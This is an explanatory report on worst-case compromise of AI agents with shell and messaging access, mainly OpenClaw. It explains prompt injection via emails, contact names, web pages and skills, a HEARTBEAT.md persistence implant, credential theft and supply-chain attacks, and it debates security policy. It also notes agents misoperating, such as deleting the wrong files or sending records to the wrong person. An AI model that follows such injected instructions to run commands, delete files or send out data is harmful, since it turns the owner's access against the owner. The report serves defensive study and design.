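# Worst-case compromise of AI agents with shell and messaging access: prompt injection, credential theft and supply chain attacks

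## How agents with a shell and an inbox work, and whom they obey

An AI agent is a language model together with software that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Some agents can do little more than search a database. Others can read and send messages and use a shell, a program for giving typed commands to an operating system. Such an agent can do much of what its owner does at a keyboard, such as installing software, moving files, logging in to services and writing to colleagues. Someone who gains control of the agent can do the same things in the owner's name.

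OpenClaw, the best-documented example, is a free, open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar apps. The user states a goal and the agent works out the steps. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* gives organising an inbox and booking a flight as typical goals. OpenClaw's team described two everyday uses when it announced version 2.0. In one, the agent watches a parent's inbox for school emails and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In the other, the owner's brother texts to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the owner tells the agent to find the answer and send it to the brother.

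OpenClaw began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It was renamed CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced these names through the project's Git history, the dated record of changes to its files. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) attributes the change to Moltbot to a trademark dispute. It also dates the name Clawdbot to the first release in November, which the Git history contradicts. In mid-February the project's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation, as Willison noted at the time. Version 2.0, officially numbered 2026.8.1, followed on the last weekend of August. According to TechSpot (2026), it contained roughly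 half of all the code changes the project had ever merged.

*OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site that hosts its code. In an August 2026 talk quoted by The AI Corner, Steinberger said that more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change, and that almost 3,000 had code in the project. These numbers measure developers' interest, not how many agents are running or what access they have.

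### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each one and the arguments it takes. The model can then respond with a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again.

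Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates the loop inside the coding agent Claude Code with an example. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model first calls for the test suite to be run in the shell, and the software runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model then calls for the source file and the test file, and the software returns their contents. In the third turn, the model calls for an edit and another test run, and this time the tests pass. Its fourth output is a sentence reporting success, with no tool call, so the loop ends. Developers can cap the number of turns or the cost, but there is no cap by default, and a complex job can chain dozens of calls.

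The model's context is everything it receives at one turn: the standing instructions (or "system prompt"), the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. In the example, the three test failures were ordinary text in the context, and they shaped what the model did next. A web page or an email that a tool fetches also enters the context as ordinary text.

The model's output affects the machine only when the software executes it, so a check that can reliably refuse an action has to run in the software, between the tool call and its execution. When the check refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries another approach.

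Some tools come with the agent, and others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A developer might connect one to give the agent access to a database or a browser.

### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw adds software to this loop for receiving messages and running commands. Its central component is the gateway, an always-running process that connects the message channels, the model and the tools. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each computer runs one gateway, which holds the connections to all the messaging apps. The owner's control apps and paired devices, such as phones, also connect to it. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes a similar long-running process in Hermes Agent, a rival that links to more than 20 messaging platforms.

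Suwansathit and colleagues identify six other parts around the gateway. Channel adapters translate between the gateway and each messaging platform. The agent runtime runs the loop. A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI usually hosts the model, although owners can run one locally. A local execution process runs commands on the owner's machine. The last two parts, skills and memory, supply text for the context.

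A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The main instructions are in a text file named SKILL.md. Owners can write skills themselves or install them from ClawHub, a public registry. Claude Code's skills follow an open standard that several AI tools share. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. A skill published by a stranger therefore has much the same authority over the agent as its owner's own instructions. Owners can use a list to limit which skills an agent sees, but according to OpenClaw's *Skills* page, the list does not restrict the shell.

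The agent's memory consists largely of files. The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw loads stored notes and instructions into the context each time. The agent can also write these files. According to The AI Bridges' *OpenClaw*, Steinberger had his agent write SOUL.md, the file that describes its personality.

A harmless request passes through nearly all of these parts. Suppose the owner asks over Telegram how much disk space is left on their home computer.

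1. The Telegram adapter receives the message, looks up the sender in the list of people who may use the agent, works out which conversation the message belongs to and hands it to the gateway.
2. The gateway queues the message, so that two requests in one conversation do not run at the same time, and starts the agent runtime.
3. The runtime builds the context. It combines OpenClaw's base prompt, the skills and the stored files, in the order of work that OpenClaw's *Agent loop* sets out, with the conversation and the new message. It sends all of this to the model.
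4. The model returns a tool call to run `df -h`, the standard Unix command for reporting free disk space.
5. The runtime passes the call to the gateway, which forwards it to the local execution process. That process compares the command with the owner's policy and runs it. Under the default settings, nobody has to approve it.
6. The command's output goes back to the runtime and into the context. The model now writes an ordinary sentence with the answer, and the gateway sends it to the owner through Telegram.

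The adapter in step 1 checks who sent the message, and the execution process in step 5 checks the command, but neither checks whether the sender asked for it. Only the model connects the command to the sender's request, and attackers target that connection.

Timers, incoming mail and automatic notifications from other services can also start a run, as the owner's messages can. According to The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*, the agent appears to take initiative because it has more kinds of input than a chatbot and processes them all in the same loop.

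Coding agents use the loop without most of the messaging. A developer starts one in a project folder and is usually there to watch it. Strangers can't message it, but it reads a lot of what they write, including code, documentation and web pages. A build-pipeline agent works inside the automated system that tests and releases software. Events such as a new bug report or a proposed change start it, and anyone can trigger them on a public project. Often nobody is watching, and the pipeline may hold the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act as someone) for publishing the software.

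### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that the model follows as an instruction even though it comes from someone without authority over the agent. It is direct if the attacker sends the text to the agent, for example in a chat message. It is indirect if the attacker places the text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. Trend Micro's researchers note that an attacker can hide the text from human readers by putting it in a document's metadata. MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, investigated OpenClaw incidents and demonstrations and found both forms among the common techniques.

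To find the iPad receipt, the agent searches the owner's email, and anyone can send the owner an email. An attacker whose message turns up in that search has placed text in the context of an agent that can read the rest of the inbox, run commands and send messages. The attacker never messaged the agent and isn't on its list of permitted users. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* likewise states that an owner is still exposed through whatever the agent reads, even if nobody else can message it.

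Older kinds of software can keep instructions separate from data. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the query and the customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the query. Language models have no equivalent. The model receives the system prompt, the owner's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and training makes the model tend to give more weight to some parts than to others, but no software enforces this. Penligent reports that NIST, the US standards agency, also traces the hijacking of agents to the missing separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

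OpenClaw labels outside content as untrusted before the model sees it. It also deletes strings that some self-hosted models would mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn, which keeps those models from reading part of an email as the system prompt. Neither measure prevents a model from following an instruction written in ordinary English in the email. A designer can't simply have the model ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because owners often want those instructions carried out, as when they ask an agent to "follow the setup steps on this page."

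HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* concludes that a model cannot perform access control once untrusted content has entered its context. This is right if access control must be guaranteed. Models refuse many injected instructions, and the better models refuse most, but an owner cannot know in advance which instructions will get through.

### The single trusted operator

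An agent's authority is everything it can do through its tools, files, accounts and network access. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets out who may use that authority. The maintainers support one trust boundary per gateway. A trust boundary is a line where software should check the input that crosses it, because the two sides have different rights. One person, or a team whose members trust each other, may be inside the boundary. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares all of its authority.

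On a team's Slack, therefore, a colleague with no account on the owner's computer can ask the agent for any file it can read. Separate conversations offer little protection, because an agent running outside a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a command can reach) can by default read and search every other agent's conversations on the same gateway, including those of other users. The identifier attached to each conversation only routes messages and grants no rights. OpenClaw has named roles for teammates, but its maintainers describe these as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation. People who distrust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or under separate operating-system accounts.

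The maintainers say they chose this because most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They advise deciding first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act, and assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

The OpenClaw project therefore does not count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. It closes such reports without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This rule is defensible, because every current agent is open to injection to some degree and no patch to OpenClaw would change that. But the default installation runs commands without asking for approval and leaves the sandbox off, so an injected instruction can reach the shell without getting past any barrier. The most direct attack on a default installation thus falls outside the project's definition of a vulnerability. The rule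 probably affects the statistics too. Only 11 of the 470 security advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected from the first months of 2026 concern the agent's context, but this does not show that injection is rare.

The admission check matters because it controls who can message the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and the agent takes part only in group chats that the owner has listed. A few workplace channels admit every member of the workspace. The check has also failed in practice. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 119 of the 470 advisories to the channel adapters, and the recurring cause was that adapters identified people by details that can change on the messaging platform.

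Even a perfect check would cover only the people who message the agent. People who write the emails, web pages and skills it reads never receive a pairing code, but their text can steer an agent that has the owner's full authority. A build-pipeline agent on a public project is even further from having a single trusted operator, because its job is to read what strangers submit.

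## What makes a compromise a worst case

An agent is compromised when an outsider, without the owner's permission, controls how it uses its authority. The attacker doesn't have to break into the computer. If a stranger emails instructions to forward a contract and the agent follows them, the stranger has compromised the agent by using the owner's access to the inbox.

Agents also do harm that no outsider planned. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call this "harmful misoperation", in which the agent turns a vague request into actions the user did not intend, such as overwriting the wrong files or sending a record to the wrong person. The loss can be as bad as in an attack, but an attacker can repeat a rare failure deliberately. An agent that botches one clean-up in a hundred will continue to fail at about that rate, whereas an attacker who finds the one wording in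 a hundred that gets past the model can send it to every agent of the same kind.

An owner can also misuse an agent, for example by having it send spam. The agent is then doing what its owner wants, and the victims are other people. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers, warns that its rule is not enough to deal with agents' mistakes or the help they give malicious users.

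When people share an agent, it can be unclear who counts as an outsider. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* does not treat a teammate who reads a colleague's conversations as an outsider, but the colleague may well see them as one.

### Ways in, authority, damage and recovery

Lists of top risks tend to rank methods of attack alongside the results of attacks. The best known come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and supply chain risks, in that order. A single attack can involve the first three. An attacker gets in through an injected email, and the agent discloses sensitive information because it has excessive agency, meaning that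 it can do more than its job requires. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a separate list for agents, with an example for most entries. That list also covers agents that misbehave on their own, with a "meltdown" at the coding platform Replit as the example.

These lists work well as checklists, but they are less useful for deciding which failure is worst, because some of the items cause others. It helps to ask about four things separately.

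| Part of a compromise | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | How the attacker's instructions or code reach the agent | Prompt injection, a malicious skill, a control page open to the internet |
| Authority gained | What the attacker can then make the agent do | Arbitrary command execution, sending messages as the owner |
| Damage | What the attacker does with that authority | Copying files, stealing credentials, emptying a mailbox |
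| Difficulty of recovery | What the owner must do to undo the damage and shut the attacker out | Reinstalling the machine, revoking keys, warning people who received false messages |

Prompt injection and supply chain attacks give an attacker a way in, but the severity of the compromise depends on what the agent can do. The same injected sentence can do far more damage through an agent with a shell than through one that can only draft replies. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, equates the impact of an injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This is a good working definition of the worst case, but it doesn't cover how likely the model is to follow the injected instructions, which needs separate evidence.

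Arbitrary command execution is the authority to run any command with the rights of the agent's process, and attackers can gain it in several ways. With a malicious skill, the attacker gains it only if the skill's text leads the model to run something. A malicious plugin doesn't depend on the model, because OpenClaw loads plugin code into the gateway's own process with the same operating-system rights, which gives the plugin's author those rights as soon as it loads.

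Credential theft is harmful in itself, but it can also enable further attacks. Willison describes how an attack on the nightly release workflow of Cline, a coding agent, could steal the secrets for publishing to npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Cline's developers did not deal promptly with a report of the weakness, and an anonymous attacker used the stolen secrets to publish a tampered version of the package, which gave the attacker a way into the computers of people who installed it. The tampered version only added a step that installed OpenClaw, but the attacker could have added something far worse.

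Practitioners ranked injection first in OWASP's 2026 list, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. People may also record incidents by their effects rather than their causes. If an injected email leads to a leak of customer data, they may record only the leak.

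### The machine and the accounts

An attacker who can run arbitrary commands can do anything on the machine that the agent's process is allowed to do, including reading, changing and deleting files and installing programs. This is the most an attacker can gain on that machine through the agent, unless they also find a flaw that raises the process's permissions or lets them escape a sandbox. The operating system sets this limit, and the owner can lower it by running the agent under a restricted user account or in a sandbox such as a container.

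This limit doesn't cover the accounts that the agent can use. The service that issued a token or session cookie decides what its holder may do, regardless of the process's rights on the owner's laptop. In one of the four OpenClaw cases that MITRE investigated, a researcher reached other people's agents through control pages left open to the internet and obtained root, the highest level of rights, but only inside the container. The agents' configuration files also held credentials for connected applications, and a container doesn't limit what someone can do with credentials they have copied.

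OpenClaw's maintainers recommend running a company's shared agent on a dedicated machine with dedicated accounts. They warn that an owner who logs the machine or its browser in to personal accounts has "collapsed the boundary" between personal and company accounts.

Recovery also differs between the machine and the accounts. Erasing the machine and reinstalling everything is tedious but well understood. For the accounts, the owner has to find and revoke every credential the agent could reach, then work out what the attacker did before that. Nobody can take back a stolen file or a payment instruction that a colleague has already followed. The worst case is therefore a compromise that starts with something any stranger can send, reaches both the shell and valuable accounts, and does harm that the owner cannot reverse or fully trace.

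### The lethal trifecta

A simpler test looks only at what an agent has access to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

Data theft by prompt injection requires untrusted content that carries the attacker's instruction, private data for the agent to take, and an outbound channel to send it through. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails even if the model follows the instruction.

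Outbound communication includes fetching a web page or loading an image from an attacker's server, since the address the agent requests can contain stolen text. Willison observes that vendors usually fix a reported attack by blocking the outbound path, which leaves the model as easy to fool as before. OpenAI offers this approach as a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the setting does not stop injected text from affecting an answer.

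It is hard to close every path through which an agent can leak data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a gap that Ayush Paul found in the web tool of Anthropic's Claude. The tool blocked addresses that the model had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site where Claude had to follow links one letter at a time, so the pages it visited spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

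Suppose an agent has a shell and reads web pages, but runs on a rented machine with no private files or logins. The trifecta is incomplete because there is nothing to steal, but an attacker who controls the shell can still delete the agent's work, plant a flaw in the code it is writing or use the machine to attack someone else. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration", or data theft, and that injection can have even nastier results.

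Meta's rule partly fills this gap. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes deletion and tampering. Willison liked the rule but objected to its diagram, which labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems could change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as the contents of a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

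On Ayzenberg's reading, the agent with a shell is low-risk only if nothing important is on its machine or reachable over its network connection. That is a much stricter condition than having no passwords on the disk, and even the absence of passwords is hard to guarantee once there is a shell. In a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, which Willison also describes, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its ordinary file tools from opening a file of cloud credentials. The model then followed instructions hidden on a web page and read the file through the shell.

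An agent with an inbox but no shell can still have all three parts of the trifecta in one tool, because strangers can write to the inbox, private mail is stored there, and the agent can send replies. In Willison's example, an email asks the agent to forward the owner's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. If a service relies on email alone to confirm a reset, the attacker can request one, receive the link and take over the account without touching the owner's computer, and the owner finds nothing in the inbox. Meta's researchers add that a hijacked email agent could send phishing messages to the owner's friends.

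An agent with only an inbox can be more dangerous than one with only a shell, because password-reset messages can let an attacker take over the owner's other accounts. A ranking based on shell access would miss this. The "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out) covers the theft of those messages but not their deletion. If the owner stops the agent from sending anything to outsiders, the trifecta is no longer complete, but an injected instruction could still make the agent empty the mailbox.

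An OpenClaw agent that reads its owner's mail and runs commands has all three properties in Meta's rule. The rule would therefore require human approval of its actions or another reliable check. OpenClaw's default settings require neither.

### Whether injection without a bug is a vulnerability

Neither side of this dispute expects models to resist prompt injection reliably. They disagree about whether to call an injection a vulnerability when the attacker exploits no error in the code. The label influences which reports developers act on and which earn a bounty.

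OpenClaw's maintainers mostly don't consider prompt injection by itself a security failure. In February 2026 OpenClaw's policy put all prompt injection attacks out of scope. A later version, still in force, excludes only attacks that consist of injection alone. The maintainers argue that the model is "not a trusted principal", so everyone should expect injected text to change what it does. They also argue that security has to come from parts that can enforce a rule, such as authentication, tool policies, sandboxes and approvals. On this view, an attack that gets past none of these has not broken a security boundary.

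Drawing on his experience as a bug hunter, Thacker (2025) estimates in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that in roughly 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application lets the model do. He describes three attacks on an email assistant that all begin with similar injected emails. One leaks data through an image, one by sending an email and one through a web request, and each needs its own fix. A developer who files all three under "prompt injection" may close two as duplicates and leave those flaws unfixed. Thacker allows for exceptions, such as an AI system that reviews security logs. If an attacker's log entry makes it ignore a real threat, the wrong judgement is itself the harm, and restricting the system's tools would not help.

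*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) rejects the label for another reason. When a vendor blocks one prompt and calls the vulnerability fixed, users feel safer even though another prompt often works the same day. The paper treats a successful injection as evidence of a trade-off between power and risk that the vendor has chosen.

Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that a risk one has to accept is still a vulnerability. The main precedent is SQL injection, in which a database treats text from a user as part of a command. Security professionals call that a vulnerability, although one could equally call it a way to deliver an attack. Miessler also fears that people who think prompt injection is unavoidable will stop looking for designs that avoid it. David C also calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability,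 but considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix and prompt injection may never have one.

MITRE's investigators start from what attackers achieve, and write that the most dangerous exploits "may not be low-level bugs alone" but abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy, which let an attacker turn ordinary features into a complete compromise. Their cases support this only in part. In one demonstration, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill, and their code ran because the agent followed the prompt. In another, a single click on a link led to control of the whole machine, but that attack depended on a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Abusing features can evidently do as much harm as exploiting a bug, but four cases are too few to show that it usually does more.

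Much of the disagreement is about what the label is for. A maintainer needs to know which code to change and can't learn that from "the model obeyed an email", while an owner needs to know what a stranger could do to them, whether or not the stranger uses a bug. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's (2026) advice to assume that someone will sometimes fool the AI, and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do, holds under either label.

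OpenClaw's policy is hardest to defend where it excludes both halves of the same attack. It rules out reports of prompt injection alone, and also reports whose only complaint is that commands run directly on the owner's machine when the sandbox is off. By Thacker's test, that direct execution is the real flaw. Google took a middle position on Antigravity, listing data theft and code execution through injection as known issues and paying no bounties for reports of them, but saying it was working on fixes.

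## How injected text becomes an arbitrary command

An owner types "summarise my unread email" to an agent that has a shell running directly on the owner's computer. One of the unread messages comes from a stranger, and it contains a sentence telling the assistant to download a program and run it. For that program to run and do harm, five things must be true:

1. The attacker's text reaches the model's context.
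2. The model follows the text as an instruction.
3. The model has a tool that accepts any command.
4. Nothing refuses the call.
5. The process that runs the command has rights that are useful to the attacker.

If the first four hold, the attacker can execute arbitrary commands, and the rights of the process determine how much harm they can do. An owner can stop the attack at any step. On a default OpenClaw installation that reads email, however, the only real uncertainty is whether the model follows the injected text, because everything else is already in place.

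### The attacker's text reaches the context

The model has to read the mail to summarise it, so it writes a tool call to fetch the unread messages. The software runs the call and returns the messages as text. So far nothing is out of order. A permitted user made the request, the command matches it, and the call ran without errors. Text from strangers is also expected, because the owner asked for mail and strangers can send it.

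OpenClaw can also pass new mail to the agent without the owner requesting it, opening the email or knowing that it has arrived. In *BrokenClaw Part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) set this up by installing OpenClaw with its standard settings on a fresh Linux machine and connecting it to Gmail. OpenClaw wrapped each message in a warning about untrusted content, but placed it in the part of the context meant for the user's own words, which models tend to give more weight than the result of a tool call. The agent handled the mail in a separate session that could still use every tool.

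Injected text can also come from outside the body of a message. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, OpenClaw could copy a Slack channel's topic or description into the system prompt, which carries more authority than anything else in the context. Version 2026.2.3 fixed this.

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security firm Imperva, describes three more routes: the name of a shared contact, the name in a vCard (a standard contact file) and the label on a shared location. The attacker sends the owner a contact with an instruction in its name. The messaging app shows only the beginning of a long name, so the owner sees an ordinary contact. If the owner then shares the contact with the agent, perhaps to look up the person's business, the full name enters the agent's context. OpenClaw marked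 text from web pages as untrusted, but it inserted these names and labels into the owner's message without any marking.

Imperva tested all three routes with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each time, the agent downloaded and ran the researchers' script, which only created an empty file as proof. OpenClaw's developers responded in version 2026.4.23 by moving contact names, vCard fields and location labels into a separate, structured part of the input for untrusted details. This stops the attacker's text from appearing to come from the owner, but the model still receives it. Imperva saw similar patterns in other assistants.

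An owner could have the agent read mail only from people the owner knows. That would stop the stranger's email in the example and is worth doing where the job allows. But a friend can forward a stranger's message, and an attacker can take over a friend's account. In Imperva's attack, the owner gives the agent the text themselves. The restriction also means the agent will never mention an enquiry from a new client. Blocking all outside text would prevent this attack, but the agent could then do little with an inbox.

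### The model follows the text

The context now holds the owner's request and the stranger's instruction. The model should summarise the email and perhaps warn that it contains a suspicious request. If the injection works, the model instead writes a tool call to download and run the program. The call contains a tool name and a command, but no reliable record of whose request it serves. The software receives it in the session the owner's request started, in the same format as the call that fetched the mail.

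Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) tests almost exactly this case. The author installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi with a throwaway Gmail account, fake files and a small version of the open model Qwen3. A timer prompted the agent every five minutes to fetch an unread email and summarise it. The author then sent an email from an address unknown to the agent, asking for bank details.

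The agent listed the contents of the Documents folder, picked out a fake bank statement and emailed it back as an attachment, although the first email hadn't named a file, included a command or explained how to reply. A second email got the agent to delete the whole folder, on the pretext of keeping a birthday surprise secret. A third got it to download and run a script to help with an unspecified "IT problem".

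OpenAI's GPT-4o mini complied as readily as Qwen3, but GPT-5 Nano read the financial documents and always asked for confirmation before finishing the task. Two of Google's Gemini Flash models wouldn't delete files or run scripts without confirmation. Both searched for the bank details, but the test reached a usage limit before either could send them. The author tried only a few emails on small, cheap models, so the test provides little evidence about the best models, but it does show that attacking a weak one takes little skill.

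Better models often recognise this kind of trick, but an attacker can keep rewriting an email until one version works. veganmosfet found that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 detected injected instructions "very reliably" and refused to run code that looked malicious, but still found an email that worked on each model. Both models downloaded a folder of the attacker's code and restarted the gateway, which then loaded the code as a plugin. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.6 said the attacker's request came from the owner and gave it priority over the summaries.

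OpenClaw later gave each marker around untrusted content a random identifier that an attacker can't guess. Opus 4.6 still followed the instructions in the malicious email. Ordinary software would have rejected a marker with the wrong identifier, but only the model processed these markers, and nothing forced it to check that the identifiers matched.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *BrokenClaw Part 7* (June 2026), veganmosfet asked an OpenClaw agent running Opus 4.8 to summarise new emails, and it ran untrusted code from the internet in eight of ten attempts. The researcher had already refined the malicious email, so a typical one would presumably succeed much less often, but a determined attacker can refine an email in the same way.

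Imperva's researchers also hid their instruction in an image, and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't follow it. They suspect the model's training had covered hidden text in images but not odd contact names. This is a guess based on a few trials, though it fits the other results. A model that resists familiar attacks can still fail on an unfamiliar one. If a future model never followed instructions from outsiders, the attack would fail at this step, even if the agent had unrestricted shell access.

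### A tool accepts any command

OpenClaw's `exec` tool takes a shell command as text, and almost any text counts as a command. When a tool call arrives, the software can check that it names a real tool and fills in the right argument. A command to run a stranger's program passes this check just as a command to report free disk space does.

HiddenLayer's researchers observe that many of OpenClaw's tools are the `exec` tool with different arguments, so there is no firm boundary between them. Android Authority's agent, for example, fetched its mail by running a command-line program, so removing its shell access would also have removed its access to mail. The researchers recommend separate functions with well-defined inputs.

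In the email example, the owner could give the agent only one function, which takes a message number and returns that message's text. The agent could still write a good summary. The stranger's instruction might still lead it to mention the program in its answer or try to call a tool that doesn't exist, but no call available to it would run the program.

Removing the shell prevents arbitrary commands, but an attacker can still misuse the remaining tools, as with the stolen password-reset messages. In Android Authority's test, the agent sent the bank statement by email, which an agent with only narrow functions for finding files and sending email could also have done.

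Tools that look narrow can also combine to let an agent run arbitrary commands. In veganmosfet's attack on Opus 4.6, the model copied a folder and restarted the gateway. OpenClaw loads any plugin it finds in certain folders when it starts, so it then ran the attacker's program, although neither of the model's commands visibly did so and the model never inspected the code. The agent used the shell for both steps, but a function for saving files and another for restarting the gateway would have been enough. Tool designers therefore have to consider what the tools can do in combination, including whether the agent can write to any place from which other software loads code.

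### Nothing refuses the call

The software could still block the command before it reaches the shell, but OpenClaw's default policy allows every command. HiddenLayer published a demonstration of the consequences in February 2026.

The researchers put an injected instruction on a web page and had a user ask OpenClaw to summarize the page. The page imitated the markers OpenClaw uses for the model's own reasoning, which made the attack more reliable. The model called `exec` with a command that fetched a script from the researchers' server and ran it. OpenClaw ran the command outside any sandbox and without asking the user for approval.

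That was already enough for arbitrary command execution, but the researchers' script also added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, a file of recurring tasks that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt and has the model act on every 30 minutes by default. The new instructions told the model to visit the researchers' server, look for tasks and carry them out. The researchers could then keep giving the agent orders without another injection. MITRE describes the result as a "persistent, automated command & control implant".

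A check that looks only for strange commands could pass every step of this attack, as it could pass the download in the email example. Developers often install programs by fetching a script and running it in a single command, and an owner may well want an agent to do the same. The later visits to the server were web requests that the agent made on its regular schedule. HiddenLayer demonstrated that this route exists but gave no success rate. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* reports a similar route from injected text to commands on the owner's machine, in which the agent first connected itself to a chat channel that the attacker controlled.

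Users can change these OpenClaw settings. The software warns them about the danger during installation and offers a sandbox. veganmosfet confirmed that putting the mail session in a sandbox and blocking its tools stopped the original attack, but later reported a way around those protections. Even a cautious user may have trouble knowing what is enabled. HiddenLayer found that the settings page showed the tool for fetching web pages as disabled when it was enabled.

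An approval step is useful only if the software holds the command until the owner approves it by a route the attacker can't use. A refusal by the model is not a substitute. In Android Authority's test, GPT-5 Nano asked for confirmation, and the attack stalled because the job ran on a timer and nobody answered. The author points out that the attacker could have supplied the confirmation if the agent had been listening on a live messaging service. Automatic approval also has weaknesses. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes text in a software library's source code that led coding agents to run an attacker's code in modes designed to work without constant approval.

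If the software had asked for approval before installing the stranger's program, the owner would have seen the request while the agent was summarizing email. The owner might still have clicked "yes", but the attacker would have had to fool the owner as well as the model.

### The process has useful rights

The operating system makes the last check, based on which account the process runs under and what that account may do. An agent that the owner started without a sandbox runs under the owner's account, and so does the stranger's program when the agent runs it. The operating system has no information about the email, so it lets the program open the owner's documents.

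HiddenLayer's researchers used these rights to collect credentials. OpenClaw kept the keys for model providers and the tokens for messaging apps in a single unencrypted file, which the agent's process could read. At its next scheduled check-in, the agent found a new task on the researchers' server and sent them the file's contents.

By contrast, Android Authority's author lost nothing. Every attack worked with Qwen3, but the machine held only fake documents and the email account was disposable. The author had left the rest of the attack chain intact but removed most of the access that an attacker could use. Some access remained, and the author warns that a real attacker could have moved from the Raspberry Pi to the home network. The result of Imperva's tests was likewise harmless only because of the script the researchers chose.

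An agent needs some rights to be useful. One that summarises email has to read email, so whoever controls it can read email too. But it doesn't need access to the documents folder or the file of keys, or the right to install programs. An owner can also remove rights one at a time, unlike the other four conditions, and each removal limits the damage even when the attack succeeds.

### Attacks that need software flaws

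In the attacks by HiddenLayer, Android Authority and veganmosfet, OpenClaw did what its developers built it to do. veganmosfet writes that the software "behaves as expected, designed and documented". There was no coding error for a patch to correct, although different defaults would have blocked the attacks.

Imperva's attack is harder to classify because it needed both a weakness in OpenClaw's code, the missing markers, and a model that would follow the injected text. A patch fixed the missing markers. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts the attack with a phishing weakness that another security firm, Varonis, found in OpenClaw. No patch fixes the phishing weakness, and the remedy is to limit what the agent can do on its own.

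An attack reported in July 2026 relied much more heavily on bugs. According to Secure Blink, a security news site, a researcher showed how a crafted WhatsApp message could lead to code running on the owner's machine from an agent whose tools ran in a sandbox. The attack used three flaws, all since patched:

- The first was in the filter for environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts and that can change what it does. Some of the attacker's variables survived the filter.
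- The second involved Git, the standard program for managing versions of code. Git has a connection method that can run a command, and OpenClaw failed to block its use.
- The third was in the rules about which directories the sandbox could reach. By getting past them, the attacker could act on the machine outside.

The first two flaws in the chain let the attacker turn a restricted operation into a command of their choice, and the third gave that command useful rights. Under the default settings, an attacker would have needed none of them, because the `exec` tool already accepted any command and ran it directly on the owner's machine. The flaws matter to owners who had added barriers and relied on them.

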